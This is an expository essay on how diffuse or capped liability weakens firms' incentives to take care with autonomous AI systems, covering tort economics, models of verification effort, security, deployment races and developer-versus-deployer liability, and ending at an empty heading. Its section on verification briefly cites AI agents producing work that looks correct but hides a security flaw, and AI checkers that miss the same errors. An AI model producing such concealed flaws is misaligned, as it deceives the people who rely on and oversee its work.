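# Diffuse liability and the incentive to deploy risky autonomous systems

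## How liability enters the decision to deploy

Liability is diffuse when many parties share it, or when a victim would struggle to prove it against any of them, so that none of them expects to bear the whole loss. The idea comes from the economics of accident law, which studies how the prospect of paying damages changes what people and firms do. It applies to autonomous systems, from driverless cars to AI agents (AI systems that act toward a goal without step-by-step human instruction), because several firms are usually involved in each one. A developer builds the system and a deployer puts it to use, though one firm may do both.

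The problem is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. A factory that pollutes a river sets its prices without counting the losses to fishermen downstream, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes advanced AI as a similar case, in which training and deploying the most capable systems creates risks, including catastrophic ones, that the developers do not bear. Tort law is one way to make injurers bear the losses they cause, because it lets accident victims recover those losses from them. How much an injurer ends up paying depends on the liability rule, what victims can prove and how much money the injurer has.

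### Care, activity and the rules of liability

Anyone who runs a dangerous activity makes two separate choices. One is the activity level, meaning whether to do the activity and how much of it to do. The other is the care level, meaning how much effort or money to put into making it safer. A driver chooses how many miles to drive and how attentively to drive. A firm with an AI agent chooses how many jobs to give the agent and how much testing and supervision to pay for.

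Courts apply two main liability rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, a standard the court sets. Negligence is by far the more common rule. According to the survey *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

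In the simplest model, only the injurer can affect the risk. It spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less and less. The best level of care, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h. A strictly liable injurer pays both parts of that sum, so it picks x\* out of self-interest. An injurer under negligence also picks x\*, because spending that much meets the standard and it then owes nothing more. If it spends less, it faces x + p(x)h, which is at least x\* + p(x\*)h and so more than x\*. Both rules therefore produce the right care, provided that the injurer can pay and the court can see what happened.

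Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the level of an activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxis, which sometimes hit pedestrians even when driven carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for those accidents, so fares do not reflect them and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and demand falls. If b(z) is the benefit of carrying on an activity z times, the socially optimal z is where the benefit of one more round equals x\* + p(x\*)h, the cost of reasonable care plus the expected harm that remains. Under negligence, a careful injurer continues until that benefit equals x\* alone. Negligence is therefore worst at controlling activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care.

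Negligence is also harder for a court to apply than strict liability, because the court must work out what the best precautions were and which ones the injurer took, rather than only measure the harm. Courts leave out of the negligence standard any precaution that nobody can check afterwards, such as how often a driver looked in the mirror, so the injurer has little reason to take it.

Other rules determine who pays, and how much, when more than one party is involved. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Under non-joint liability, also called several liability, each party owes only its own share. A right of contribution lets a party that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for the wrongs of another acting on its behalf. A liability cap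 is a legal or contractual limit on the damages a party can be made to pay.

### The firm's sum and society's

These pieces fit into one comparison. Suppose that a firm would gain V from deploying a system and would spend x on care. An accident would happen with probability p(x) and do harm H to other people. A court would hold the firm liable with probability q, for a share s of the harm, and could collect no more than the firm's assets A, which here include its insurance. A firm that cares only about its expected profit deploys if

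V − x − p(x) · q · min(sH, A) > 0,

where min(sH, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. Society gains only if

V − x − p(x) · H > 0.

The last term in the firm's sum is its expected liability, which is the chance of the harm times the chance of being held liable times the amount it would actually pay. Society's test here uses V as the whole benefit, so V in the second line should be larger when customers or the public gain more than the firm collects.

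In an invented example, the gain V is $2 billion, the harm H is $100 billion and the chance of an accident is 5%. Victims have an even chance of proving their case (q = 0.5). The firm would then owe the whole loss (s = 1), but it has only $20 billion to pay with. If it spends nothing on care, its expected liability is 5% × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $0.5 billion. The firm therefore expects a net gain of $1.5 billion and deploys. The expected harm is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, so society's expected net loss is $3 billion.

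Suppose an engineer proposes a safety measure that costs $0.3 billion and halves the chance of an accident. It would spare other people $2.5 billion in expected harm, but the firm refuses it because it would save the firm only $0.25 billion, half of its expected liability. The firm therefore takes too little care as well as engaging in too much activity. Even with the measure, society would lose $0.8 billion from deployment, since the $2 billion gain is less than the $0.3 billion cost of the measure plus the remaining $2.5 billion of expected harm. On these numbers, the right decision is not to deploy the system.

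Once the harm exceeds what the firm owns, any further harm does not affect the firm's decision. Its calculation would still include only $0.5 billion for an accident costing $1 trillion.

### Four ways in which liability falls short of harm

Sharing affects liability through s. If ten parties each owe a tenth of the $100 billion, each faces $10 billion. Each party's expected liability drops to $0.25 billion, and it would pay at most $0.125 billion for a measure that halves the risk. Splitting the liability between two parties would change nothing in this example, because half of $100 billion is still more than the $20 billion that each could pay. Whether sharing weakens a firm's incentives therefore depends on how much the firm can pay and, as the theory of joint wrongdoing shows, on the liability rule.

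Difficulty of proof affects q. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause. Shavell points out that a firm that expects always to fall on one side of this threshold can expect to pay in every case or in none. Suppose that other causes give a 3% chance of some illness and a firm's pollution adds 2%. The firm is then the cause in 40% of cases, so it never pays. One remedy is proportional liability, under which the firm would pay 40% of the damages in every case. Since the illness has a 5% chance of occurring, the firm's expected payment would be 2% of the damages, which matches the risk it adds. But the court must know the firm's own contribution to the risk. If the court uses market share instead, a firm with a safer product pays as though its product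 were average.

Another remedy for weak proof is to raise damages. If only half of those who ought to pay are caught, doubling the award restores the right expected liability. In general, if a fraction q are caught, the award must be multiplied by 1/q. This achieves nothing in the worked example, because the firm has only $20 billion and would lose all of it whether the judgment was $100 billion or $200 billion.

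A firm that lacks money can pay damages only up to its assets, A, a problem that economists have studied in a separate literature. The remaining gap arises when a law or contract moves the cost to someone else. If liability is capped at L, the firm pays the smallest of sH, A and L, so a low cap gives even a rich firm the incentives of a poor one. Shavell finds that such caps lead to too little care and too much activity under strict liability. An indemnity, a promise by another party to pay the firm's damages, also removes the cost from the firm's calculation, though the other party may include it in the price it charges for the promise.

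### Injurers who cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages that a court could order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that brings a $30,000 judgment. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, simply because it could never lose more than the $100 million. Having built the plant, it might also spend too little on safety. Size is no protection here, because what counts is assets relative to harm. As Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes, a firm with considerable assets is judgment-proof too when the accident is a large enough catastrophe. (Trout works for a company that insures AI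 risks.)

Shavell proved that under strict liability, an injurer with very low assets takes no care, and above that point its care rises gradually with its assets. Under negligence, an injurer with very low assets also takes no care, but its care jumps to the full standard while its assets are still worth less than the harm it might cause. An injurer with the same assets would take less care under strict liability, because reasonable care removes all liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability.

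The worked example follows the same pattern. Suppose the court treats the $0.3 billion measure as reasonable care. Under negligence, the firm can spend $0.3 billion and owe nothing, or refuse and face $0.5 billion in expected liability. It therefore buys the measure it refused under strict liability. Any firm with assets above $12 billion would do the same, compared with $24 billion under strict liability. But the firm still deploys, because once it has bought the measure it doesn't expect to pay for the accidents that remain.

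| Rule and circumstances | Buys the measure? | Deploys? | Society's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, even odds of proof, $20bn in assets | No | Yes | −$3bn |
| Negligence, even odds of proof, $20bn in assets | Yes | Yes | −$0.8bn |
| Negligence, certain proof, assets above $100bn | Yes | Yes | −$0.8bn |
| Strict liability, even odds of proof, assets above $100bn | Yes | Yes | −$0.8bn |
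| Strict liability, certain proof, assets above $100bn | Not needed | No | 0 |

A negligence rule therefore leads to too much activity, even if injurers have more money or victims have better evidence. Strict liability can produce the right levels of both care and activity, but only when injurers can pay and victims can prove their case. If injurers have too few assets to pay, neither level will be right.

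The economist Randolph Beard later qualified the result on care, pointing out that limited assets can also subsidize spending on safety. If an accident would cost a firm everything it has, the firm might otherwise have paid the money it spends on safety to its victims, so care is in effect cheaper. Shavell replied, and Trout agrees, that this matters less the rarer the accident. In the worked example, the subsidy on the $0.3 billion measure would be worth about $4 million, too little to change the firm's decision. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, likewise separates care that costs money from care that takes effort, the kind Shavell assumed, when comparing the two rules.

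Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily, even though it would cover harms they can't pay for themselves. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought full cover for a $100,000 judgment, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victim would otherwise have borne. In Shavell's model, an injurer that cares only about expected profit buys no cover if its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, and one that dislikes risk buys none until its assets pass a critical level.

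If the law makes liability insurance compulsory, the firm pays for the risk in advance through its premiums, whatever its assets. Whether it also takes more care depends on whether the insurer can verify its precautions. In the worked example, the fair premium for the full $100 billion of cover would be $2.5 billion, or $1.25 billion if the insurer could verify the safety measure, so the firm would spend $0.3 billion on the measure to get the discount. If the insurer could not verify it, the firm would gain nothing from the measure. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Shavell shows that compulsory cover can then leave an injurer less careful than it would be with its own assets at stake.

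Even with a well-informed insurer, the firm in the example makes the wrong decision. It still makes $0.45 billion after paying for the measure and the cheaper premium, so it deploys. The premium reflects only the judgments that victims are likely to win. The gaps interact, so doubling the damages had no effect alone but would keep the firm from deploying if the law also required cover for the larger sum. Cover must also be available on the scale of the harm. Weil calls some AI risks uninsurable because the award would bankrupt the liable party or the disaster would leave no functioning court to enforce it.

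The other remedies that Shavell reviews also have limits. A minimum asset requirement excludes poor injurers, including some who should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars, but whose expected loss is only $100,000, should operate if its owner is willing to pay about $100,000 to do so. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some such owners. Vicarious liability, such as holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary, reduces risk only to the extent that the party held liable has assets of its own and can control the injurer. Direct safety regulation can force a firm to take care that liability would not induce, if the regulator knows what to require, but a firm that complies still pays nothing for the remaining harm and so has too great an incentive to continue the activity. Criminal penalties can deter people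 who have too few assets for liability to deter them, but imposing those penalties is costly to society.

### Dividing the damages

The common intuition is that splitting a loss among several wrongdoers leaves each with too little reason to be careful. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, illustrates this with two factories that discharge waste into a lake that can absorb the waste of only one. A filter costs 6, and contamination does harm of 10. One factory should fit a filter, since it costs less than the harm it would prevent. But if each factory expects to pay half the damages, or 5, neither will spend 6 on a filter.

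Splitting damages among several injurers need not reduce the care they take, however, if the negligence rule is clearly defined. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that the split makes no difference to care so long as courts set the standard correctly. Golding (1982) gives a proof in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*. Suppose two injurers spend x and y on care, P is the resulting chance of an accident, h is the harm, and the court requires the amounts x\* and y\* that minimize x + y + P·h. If one injurer complies and the other does not, the second is the only negligent party and owes all the damages. The second injurer therefore weighs the full harm against the cost of its own care, and complies too.

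The remaining case to rule out is one in which both parties fall short. Suppose the first would pay a share s of the damages and the second the rest. Both would prefer carelessness only if x + s·P·h < x\* and y + (1 − s)·P·h < y\*. Adding these gives x + y + P·h < x\* + y\*, which is impossible because x\* and y\* minimize total cost, including the cost of accidents. Since s cancels in the sum, the result holds however the damages are split.

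This logic doesn't apply to the two factories because nobody has told either of them to fit the filter. If the court's standard had required one particular factory to fit it, that factory alone would have been negligent without a filter and would have owed 10, so it would have spent the 6. The result therefore depends on a standard that assigns precautions to particular parties in advance, and such a standard may not exist for a new technology that several firms build and run together.

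Another condition, Golding notes, is that courts must know as much as injurers do about the cost of care. A car manufacturer knows how much fuel economy it must give up to make a particular model safer, but a jury does not. If the court sets one standard for all firms, those that can improve safety cheaply will only meet the standard when they should exceed it. Those for which safety is expensive may prefer to be negligent, and then the division of damages matters again. Golding shows that shares that rise with a party's carelessness can do better than fixed ones. Weil raises a related problem, that a negligence rule for AI would require only well-established safety practices and give developers no reason to look for new ones. Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect, because an injurer that fears a court will err may take more care than is worthwhile, or leave the market, as some suppliers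 of medical implants did.

The result also depends on joint and several liability. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) found that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998) restates the argument with two firms that dump waste in one landfill. Suppose one firm keeps to the standard and the other dumps more than it allows. Under negligence with joint and several liability, the careless firm pays for all the extra damage. Under negligence with non-joint liability, it pays only in proportion to its waste. The rest is attributed to the careful firm, which owes nothing because it met the standard. The victim therefore bears that share, and the careless firm has too little reason to reduce its dumping.

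Strict liability does worse in their model, however the victim is allowed to collect. Damage grows faster than the amount of waste, so each extra load one firm dumps raises the other firm's bill as well as its own, and both dump too much. To stop both from dumping too much, each would have to pay for the full damage its own last load adds, but their combined payments would then exceed the victim's loss.

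This analysis assumes that both firms can pay. Kornhauser and Revesz also consider a landfill shared by a solvent firm and a firm with no assets, which therefore dumps as much as it likes. Under joint and several liability, the solvent firm is liable for all the damage. A very rich firm responds by dumping less, but a firm with moderate assets may face a combined bill that would bankrupt it however little it dumped, so it dumps freely too. Kornhauser and Revesz compare this effect to falling dominoes. Non-joint liability would leave that firm with a smaller bill and a reason to dump less, so neither rule is better at all levels of wealth.

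The optimistic result depends on joint and several liability, a rule that many US states have moved away from. Guttel and colleagues count nearly 40 states that have changed their law on multiple injurers, mostly by replacing that rule with several liability. One justification was that joint and several liability made firms too cautious by charging them for the wrongs of others. Guttel and colleagues agree that shared liability can produce too much care, but they attribute this to a failure of coordination. If the lake in their example could not absorb even one factory's waste, both factories would need filters, at a total cost of 12 to prevent harm of 10, so it would be better to fit none. Yet once one factory has fitted a filter, the other faces the full 10 alone and will spend 6 to avoid it. Changing how the damages are split does not help, because a factory with a filter owes no damages.

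### What contracts can and cannot repair

The parties may also agree among themselves who bears the loss. If a developer can reduce a risk more cheaply than a deployer can, the two have reason to assign the loss to the developer, whatever the law initially says, and adjust the price accordingly. Shavell notes that several injurers who act in concert choose the right precautions even under strict liability, because together they bear the full loss. Guttel and colleagues caution that basic rules of contract and tort law discourage such coordination.

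Contracts with victims can also give a firm reason to take care, when the victims are customers who understand the danger. Shavell's 1980 article uses the example of food poisoning in restaurants. Diners who know how risky each restaurant is will weigh the risk along with the price of a meal, so a dirty restaurant will lose business even if it is never held liable. If diners know only the average risk, no restaurant can charge more for being cleaner, and hygiene suffers everywhere. If they underestimate the risk, they also eat out too often.

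Most people whom an autonomous system might harm, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi, have no contract with its developer or deployer. An agreement between those two can shift the costs that the law places on them, but it cannot make them bear costs that the law places on neither. In the worked example, the firm could bargain with its partners over $0.5 billion of expected liability. The other $4.5 billion of expected harm falls on people who have no part in that bargaining.

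## Models of AI deployment when no one pays for failures

The basic model treats care as a single purchase that lowers the chance of a single accident. With AI agents, an important precaution is to have a person check their work, and that person's time may cost far more than the work itself. Four recent models extend the logic of expected liability to AI by adding the cost of checking, losses from hacking, pressure from rivals, and the division of work between developer and deployer. All four are theoretical, and their numbers illustrate mechanisms but don't estimate the size of the effects.

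### How much checking a firm will buy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) distinguishes the cost of having an agent do a task from the cost of checking the result. Growing computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing the task. The cost of checking does not fall in the same way, because it depends on an expert's wage and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show. A programming error may show in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years. Many tasks therefore become cheap to hand to an agent but remain expensive to check.

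In the model, L_a is the amount of work that agents do. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents' behavior matches what people intend. B is the firm's checking effort (strictly, the most it will pay to check a task), and C(B) is the total cost of that effort. The verifiable share, s_v, is the part of the agents' work that people can check at a price the firm will pay, so it rises with B. The harmful output that nobody checks is then

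(1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a.

Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because it looks like good work. One of their examples is code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw.

The remaining quantity, ℓ, is the "priced liability wedge", the amount the firm pays for each unit of unchecked harmful output. It includes legal damages, insurance requirements, regulatory penalties and lost reputation. If each unit does one dollar of harm, ℓ is the fraction of the harm that the firm pays for. In the earlier example, the firm expected to pay $0.5 billion of $5 billion in expected harm, so its ℓ was 0.1.

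For a given amount of agents' work, the firm chooses B to minimize the cost of checking plus the cost of failures:

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v(B))L_a.

A little more effort adds C'(B) to the first term. It takes ℓ(1 − τ)L_a · s_v'(B) off the second, where s_v'(B) is the extra share of work that the added effort covers. The firm adds effort until the two are equal:

C'(B) = ℓ(1 − τ) · L_a · s_v'(B).

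As ℓ goes to zero, so does the right-hand side. Checking still costs money but no longer saves the firm any, so effort falls to its minimum. Catalini and colleagues expect this where harm is diffuse, enforcement is weak or the penalty for failure is low.

To illustrate with a functional form that is not from the paper, suppose that s_v = B/(B + 1), C(B) = B and (1 − τ)L_a = 100. The condition becomes 1 = 100ℓ/(B + 1)², so B = 10√ℓ − 1, or zero if that is negative.

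| ℓ | Checking effort B | Harmful output unchecked | Cost to the firm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 32 | 5.3 | 34 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

As ℓ falls, the firm's costs fall from 19 to 1, while society's rise from 19 to 100. The firm stops checking before ℓ reaches zero, because when ℓ is 0.01 or less, even the first bit of effort saves the firm no more than it costs.

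A firm that deploys more agents checks more, but not enough to keep unchecked harmful output from rising. If the firm at ℓ = 0.04 deploys four times as many agents, it raises B from 1 to 3, but unchecked harmful output still doubles, from 50 to 100. Better alignment reduces checking. If it cuts the original fleet's harmful output from 100 units to 25, the same firm stops checking altogether. All 25 units then go unchecked, compared with 12.5 if the firm had kept B at 1.

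The collapse in checking at ℓ = 0 depends on leaving out revenue. In Catalini and colleagues' full version of the firm's problem, the firm also earns money from output, and verified work produces more output. Suppose customers would pay 4 more in total for fully checked work than for unchecked work, and proportionally more for partly checked work. The firm would then set B = 1 even with no liability, as it does at ℓ = 0.04 without the extra revenue. Catalini and colleagues argue that buyers often cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, so careful sellers lose out to cheaper ones. That is plausible where failures take years to appear, but less so where customers soon see whether the software works. Revenue also gives the firm no reason to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders.

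Catalini and colleagues assume a value of ℓ rather than measuring it, and they present this part of the paper as a sketch. Measuring ℓ from firms' behavior would be difficult because it appears in the condition only as the product ℓ(1 − τ). A firm that underestimates how often its agents misbehave will check as little as a well-informed firm with a lower ℓ. At ℓ = 0.04, a firm that expects 25 units of harmful output when the true figure is 100 will do no checking, and all 100 units will get through. Higher liability or better information about its agents would help.

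Firms may also try to save money by having one AI system check another. This raises the share of work that appears verified, but two similar systems are likely to miss the same errors. A firm may then believe it has verified 90% of its agents' work when it has caught far fewer than 90% of the mistakes.

### Cautious firms can still deploy too much

Some failures hurt the firm itself, even if no court holds it liable. An attacker who takes control of a company's AI agent can use whatever data and systems the agent can reach. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that knows this and chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Its profit is

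(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d.

Here α is the extent of deployment, d is security spending, θ is the AI's capability, and μ is how well prepared the firm is to use it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach. The damage to the firm is λαθ, where λ reflects how costly breaches are in its circumstances. The term α²/2 is the growing cost of fitting AI into more of the firm's work.

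Without any risk of a breach, the firm would choose a deployment level of α = θ + μ. If a breach is possible and λθ is above 1, the firm's best security spending at each deployment level is d = α(√(λθ) − 1). Substituting this into the profit formula gives a best deployment level of α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). This is below θ + μ, so the firm deploys less out of self-interest.

It may still not hold back enough, because a breach can also harm customers, business partners and others. Suppose that outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses. The firm then bears 1/(1 + e) of the total, which is the equivalent of ℓ in this model. If a regulator could limit deployment but left security spending to the firm, the best limit would be α = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ). Choi compares the two levels for four sectors, with θ and μ both set at 2:

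| Sector | λ | Outside loss per dollar of the firm's own (e) | Deployment with no risk | Firm's choice | Best limit for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 4.00 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The financial firm deploys less than half of what it would if breaches were impossible, but about seven times what is best for society. A firm that has cut back because of risk may therefore still bear too little of that risk. If the regulator could also set the firm's security spending, the level of deployment that is best for society would rise to 0.53, since better defenses make each use of AI safer.

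These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Choi scaled λ from IBM's 2024 estimates of what a data breach costs in each sector, setting the global average of $4.88 million to 1. The values of e are assumptions. In the model, the firm knows its expected losses before it decides. A firm that underestimated λ would deploy more widely than the table shows.

In the same model, better AI can lead a firm to deploy less. The hypothetical healthcare firm reduces its deployment from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then increases it to 1.68 as capability reaches 5. Deployment falls at first because each improvement adds more to the cost of security than to productivity. This result depends on firms giving more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act. If a firm limits access to what each task needs, whatever the system's capability, the effect weakens or disappears.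 Choi cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that the survey does not show whether access grows with capability.

The firm in Choi's model also has no competitors. A hospital that would prefer to wait might deploy anyway if it expected to lose patients to one that deployed sooner. Choi mentions this possibility but does not model it.

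### Rivals who would suffer the same catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models such a race in its most extreme form. Two rivals, which could be firms or countries, are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins most of a prize V. The other gets a share S. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose D, whichever of them deployed it. Their expected payoffs are

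leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A rival wants to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels. Going first is better whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large the catastrophe would be.

In an invented example, the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and the prize is worth 30. If D is 100, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. If D is 1,000, they expect to lose 186 and 200. Going first is better by 14 in both cases, and a rival would go first for any prize above 12.5. When D is 100, however, a rival expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 37.5, and the two rivals together expect a gain only if it is above 62.5. Tan calls the range in which a rival deploys at an expected loss the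 "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

Each rival would bear its own loss from the catastrophe in full, unlike in the usual externality. The loss does not deter deployment because a rival expects to suffer it whether or not it deploys. Losses that fall only on outsiders also do not affect the decision if neither rival has to pay for them. Tan's benchmark for society counts only the two rivals' losses, so including everyone else's would raise the prize needed to justify deployment.

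The result assumes that waiting does not prevent the catastrophe, because the other side will deploy anyway. If neither rival deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 6, so a rival that could be sure of the other's restraint would also hold back. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan acknowledges this finding but argues that the model describes the stage before a race begins. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail once a race is under way, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Reliable monitoring could still help early on by showing a leader that its rival is far behind, but near the end of the race the same information might prompt the laggard to rush out an unsafe system.

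The losses cancel only if a developer believes that its rival's system is as safe as its own. In the example with D = 100, suppose a developer thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe. If it thinks the rival's is only 70% likely to be safe, it will deploy for any prize, because it believes that going first lowers the risk of catastrophe, and a larger D makes it more eager to deploy. If it thinks the rival's is 90% likely to be safe, it will wait unless the prize is above 25. Overconfidence about one's own safety can therefore speed up a race even among developers who take the danger seriously.

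Private liability can restore the deterrent because it falls only on the rival that deploys. Tan proposes that a developer post money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, because no court might survive to award damages afterwards. If the leader stands to lose a deposit K when its system proves unsafe, the prize at which it will go first rises to

[I + (1 − π)K]/[(1 − 2S)π].

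In the example with D = 100, a deposit of 50 raises this threshold from 12.5 to 25. A deposit of 200, or 2D, raises it to 62.5, the level at which the rivals' combined gains cover their combined losses. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the full deposit is suitable only for disasters that society would survive. Smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments.

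Tan's description of when the developer loses the deposit does not quite match this formula, in which the developer loses it only if the system is unsafe. In Tan's text, the developer loses it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. Because that loss is certain, a deposit of 40 in the example would have the same effect as a deposit of 200 under the formula. But a developer with a certificate would lose nothing, so safety would depend on how well the certifier could judge the system.

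Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the follower in the example received 40% of the prize, the threshold would also rise to 62.5, even without a deposit. Tan recommends combining prize sharing with a deposit, because a developer that expects total dominance from winning might willingly forfeit a large deposit.

### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

When the developer and the deployer are separate companies, the developer can prevent failures by making the system more accurate, and the deployer can prevent them by checking its output before acting on it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask which of them should pay when a mistaken recommendation harms a third party. The deployer, which they call the operator, might be an engineer who uses AI to help design a bridge.

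If the deployer is liable, it pays for all the harm its decisions cause, so it makes the right choices about whether to use the AI, when to check it and whether to go ahead. But the developer then has no reason to improve accuracy. Customers cannot see how much it has invested, so they won't pay more for a more accurate system, and the developer owes nothing when the system fails. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the deployer may follow the AI's advice partly because doing so passes the liability to the developer.

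De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a project that earns the deployer 4 but has a 30% chance of going wrong. If it does, third parties lose 20 and the deployer suffers reputational damage worth 4. The AI advises whether to go ahead, and its advice is correct when it is reliable but no better than a coin toss when it isn't. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of the cases in which the AI was unreliable. Their formulas give the following net benefit to society for each decision, where baseline reliability is how often the AI is reliable before the developer invests in improving it.

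| Baseline reliability | Deployer liable | Developer liable | No one liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.23 | −3.20 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 | −3.20 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 | −3.20 |

When the AI's baseline reliability is 50%, a liable deployer checks every favorable recommendation before acting on it. If the developer is liable instead, it raises reliability to 63%, but the deployer checks nothing. Deployer liability is better here because the checks prevent more harm than the developer's investment would. Developer liability becomes better at a baseline of about 65%, because checks matter less when the AI makes fewer mistakes, so the best rule may change as the technology improves.

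De Chiara and colleagues say that having no liability combines the worst of both rules, because deployers are careless and developers do not invest. With these numbers the outcome is even worse, because the deployer's gain of 4 is as large as the reputational loss it risks. It therefore goes ahead with every project, whatever the AI advises. The deployer's expected gain is 2.8, while society's expected loss is 3.2.

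If reputation matters more to the deployer, making the developer liable can instead lead to too little use of AI. A deployer may avoid a project because it knows it won't check the AI and considers the risk to its reputation too great, even though it would have checked the AI and gone ahead if it were liable itself.

A compromise is to make the developer liable only if the deployer checked the output. This encourages checking, but it can also lead deployers to run wasteful checks just to pass on liability. Courts would need proof that the check took place. In some cases they would also need proof of what it found, because a deployer could otherwise discover that the AI was unreliable, use it anyway and leave the developer to pay.

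The case for making developers pay depends on customers being unable to see how accurate each system is. If they could, they would pay more for a more accurate one, and deployer liability alone would lead to the right investment and the right amount of checking. Published, trustworthy accuracy tests would therefore strengthen the case for deployer liability, provided deployers can pay for the harm they cause. For cases where they cannot, De Chiara and colleagues point to an earlier model by Hay and Spier, in which it may be desirable for the manufacturer to cover the shortfall.

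## Experiments on shared and delegated blame

The models above treat deployment as a matter of profit and loss. The people who decide for a firm may also dislike causing harm or being seen to cause it, which economists call a moral cost. Laboratory experiments test whether this moral cost falls when someone else carries out the decision or shares in it. In most of these experiments, nobody can sue, fine or otherwise punish the subjects, so expected liability is zero and cannot explain any change in their behavior.

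### Handing the decision to another person

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which players called principals either repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Hiring an agent allowed a principal to keep nearly all the money without personally refusing anyone. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

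In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who gets blamed when a decision can be delegated. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly (5 each) or unfairly (9 each for A and B, 1 each for the two receivers). In some versions, A could instead leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. One receiver, drawn at random, could then give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the others. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

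In the main version, with 144 subjects, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A when A chose the unfair split. When A delegated and B made the same choice, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when receivers could not punish and 56% did when they could. Delegating earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When the game was repeated over ten rounds, receivers did not become harsher toward players who delegated, and delegation became more common.

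When receivers could punish, the option to delegate barely changed how often splits were unfair (39% of groups with the option, 38% without), because most B players who received the decision chose fairly. However, A could not choose B, while Hamman and colleagues' principals could choose an agent. Delegation probably does more harm when the principal can look for a less scrupulous delegate.

In another version, A could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose the unfair split directly. With a human delegate, the total that A and B lost hardly changed (5.3 points, compared with 5.0 without delegation), so the blame moved to B. With the die, the total fell from 5.0 to 3.7, so some of the blame disappeared.

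An AI agent, like the die, has no money of its own to lose, but observers may still blame the people around it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judged cases in which a team's work had a morally bad outcome. They held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. That human may be a supervisor, such as the safety driver in a test car, rather than the person who decided to deploy the AI.

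### Groups in which no one's choice seems to matter

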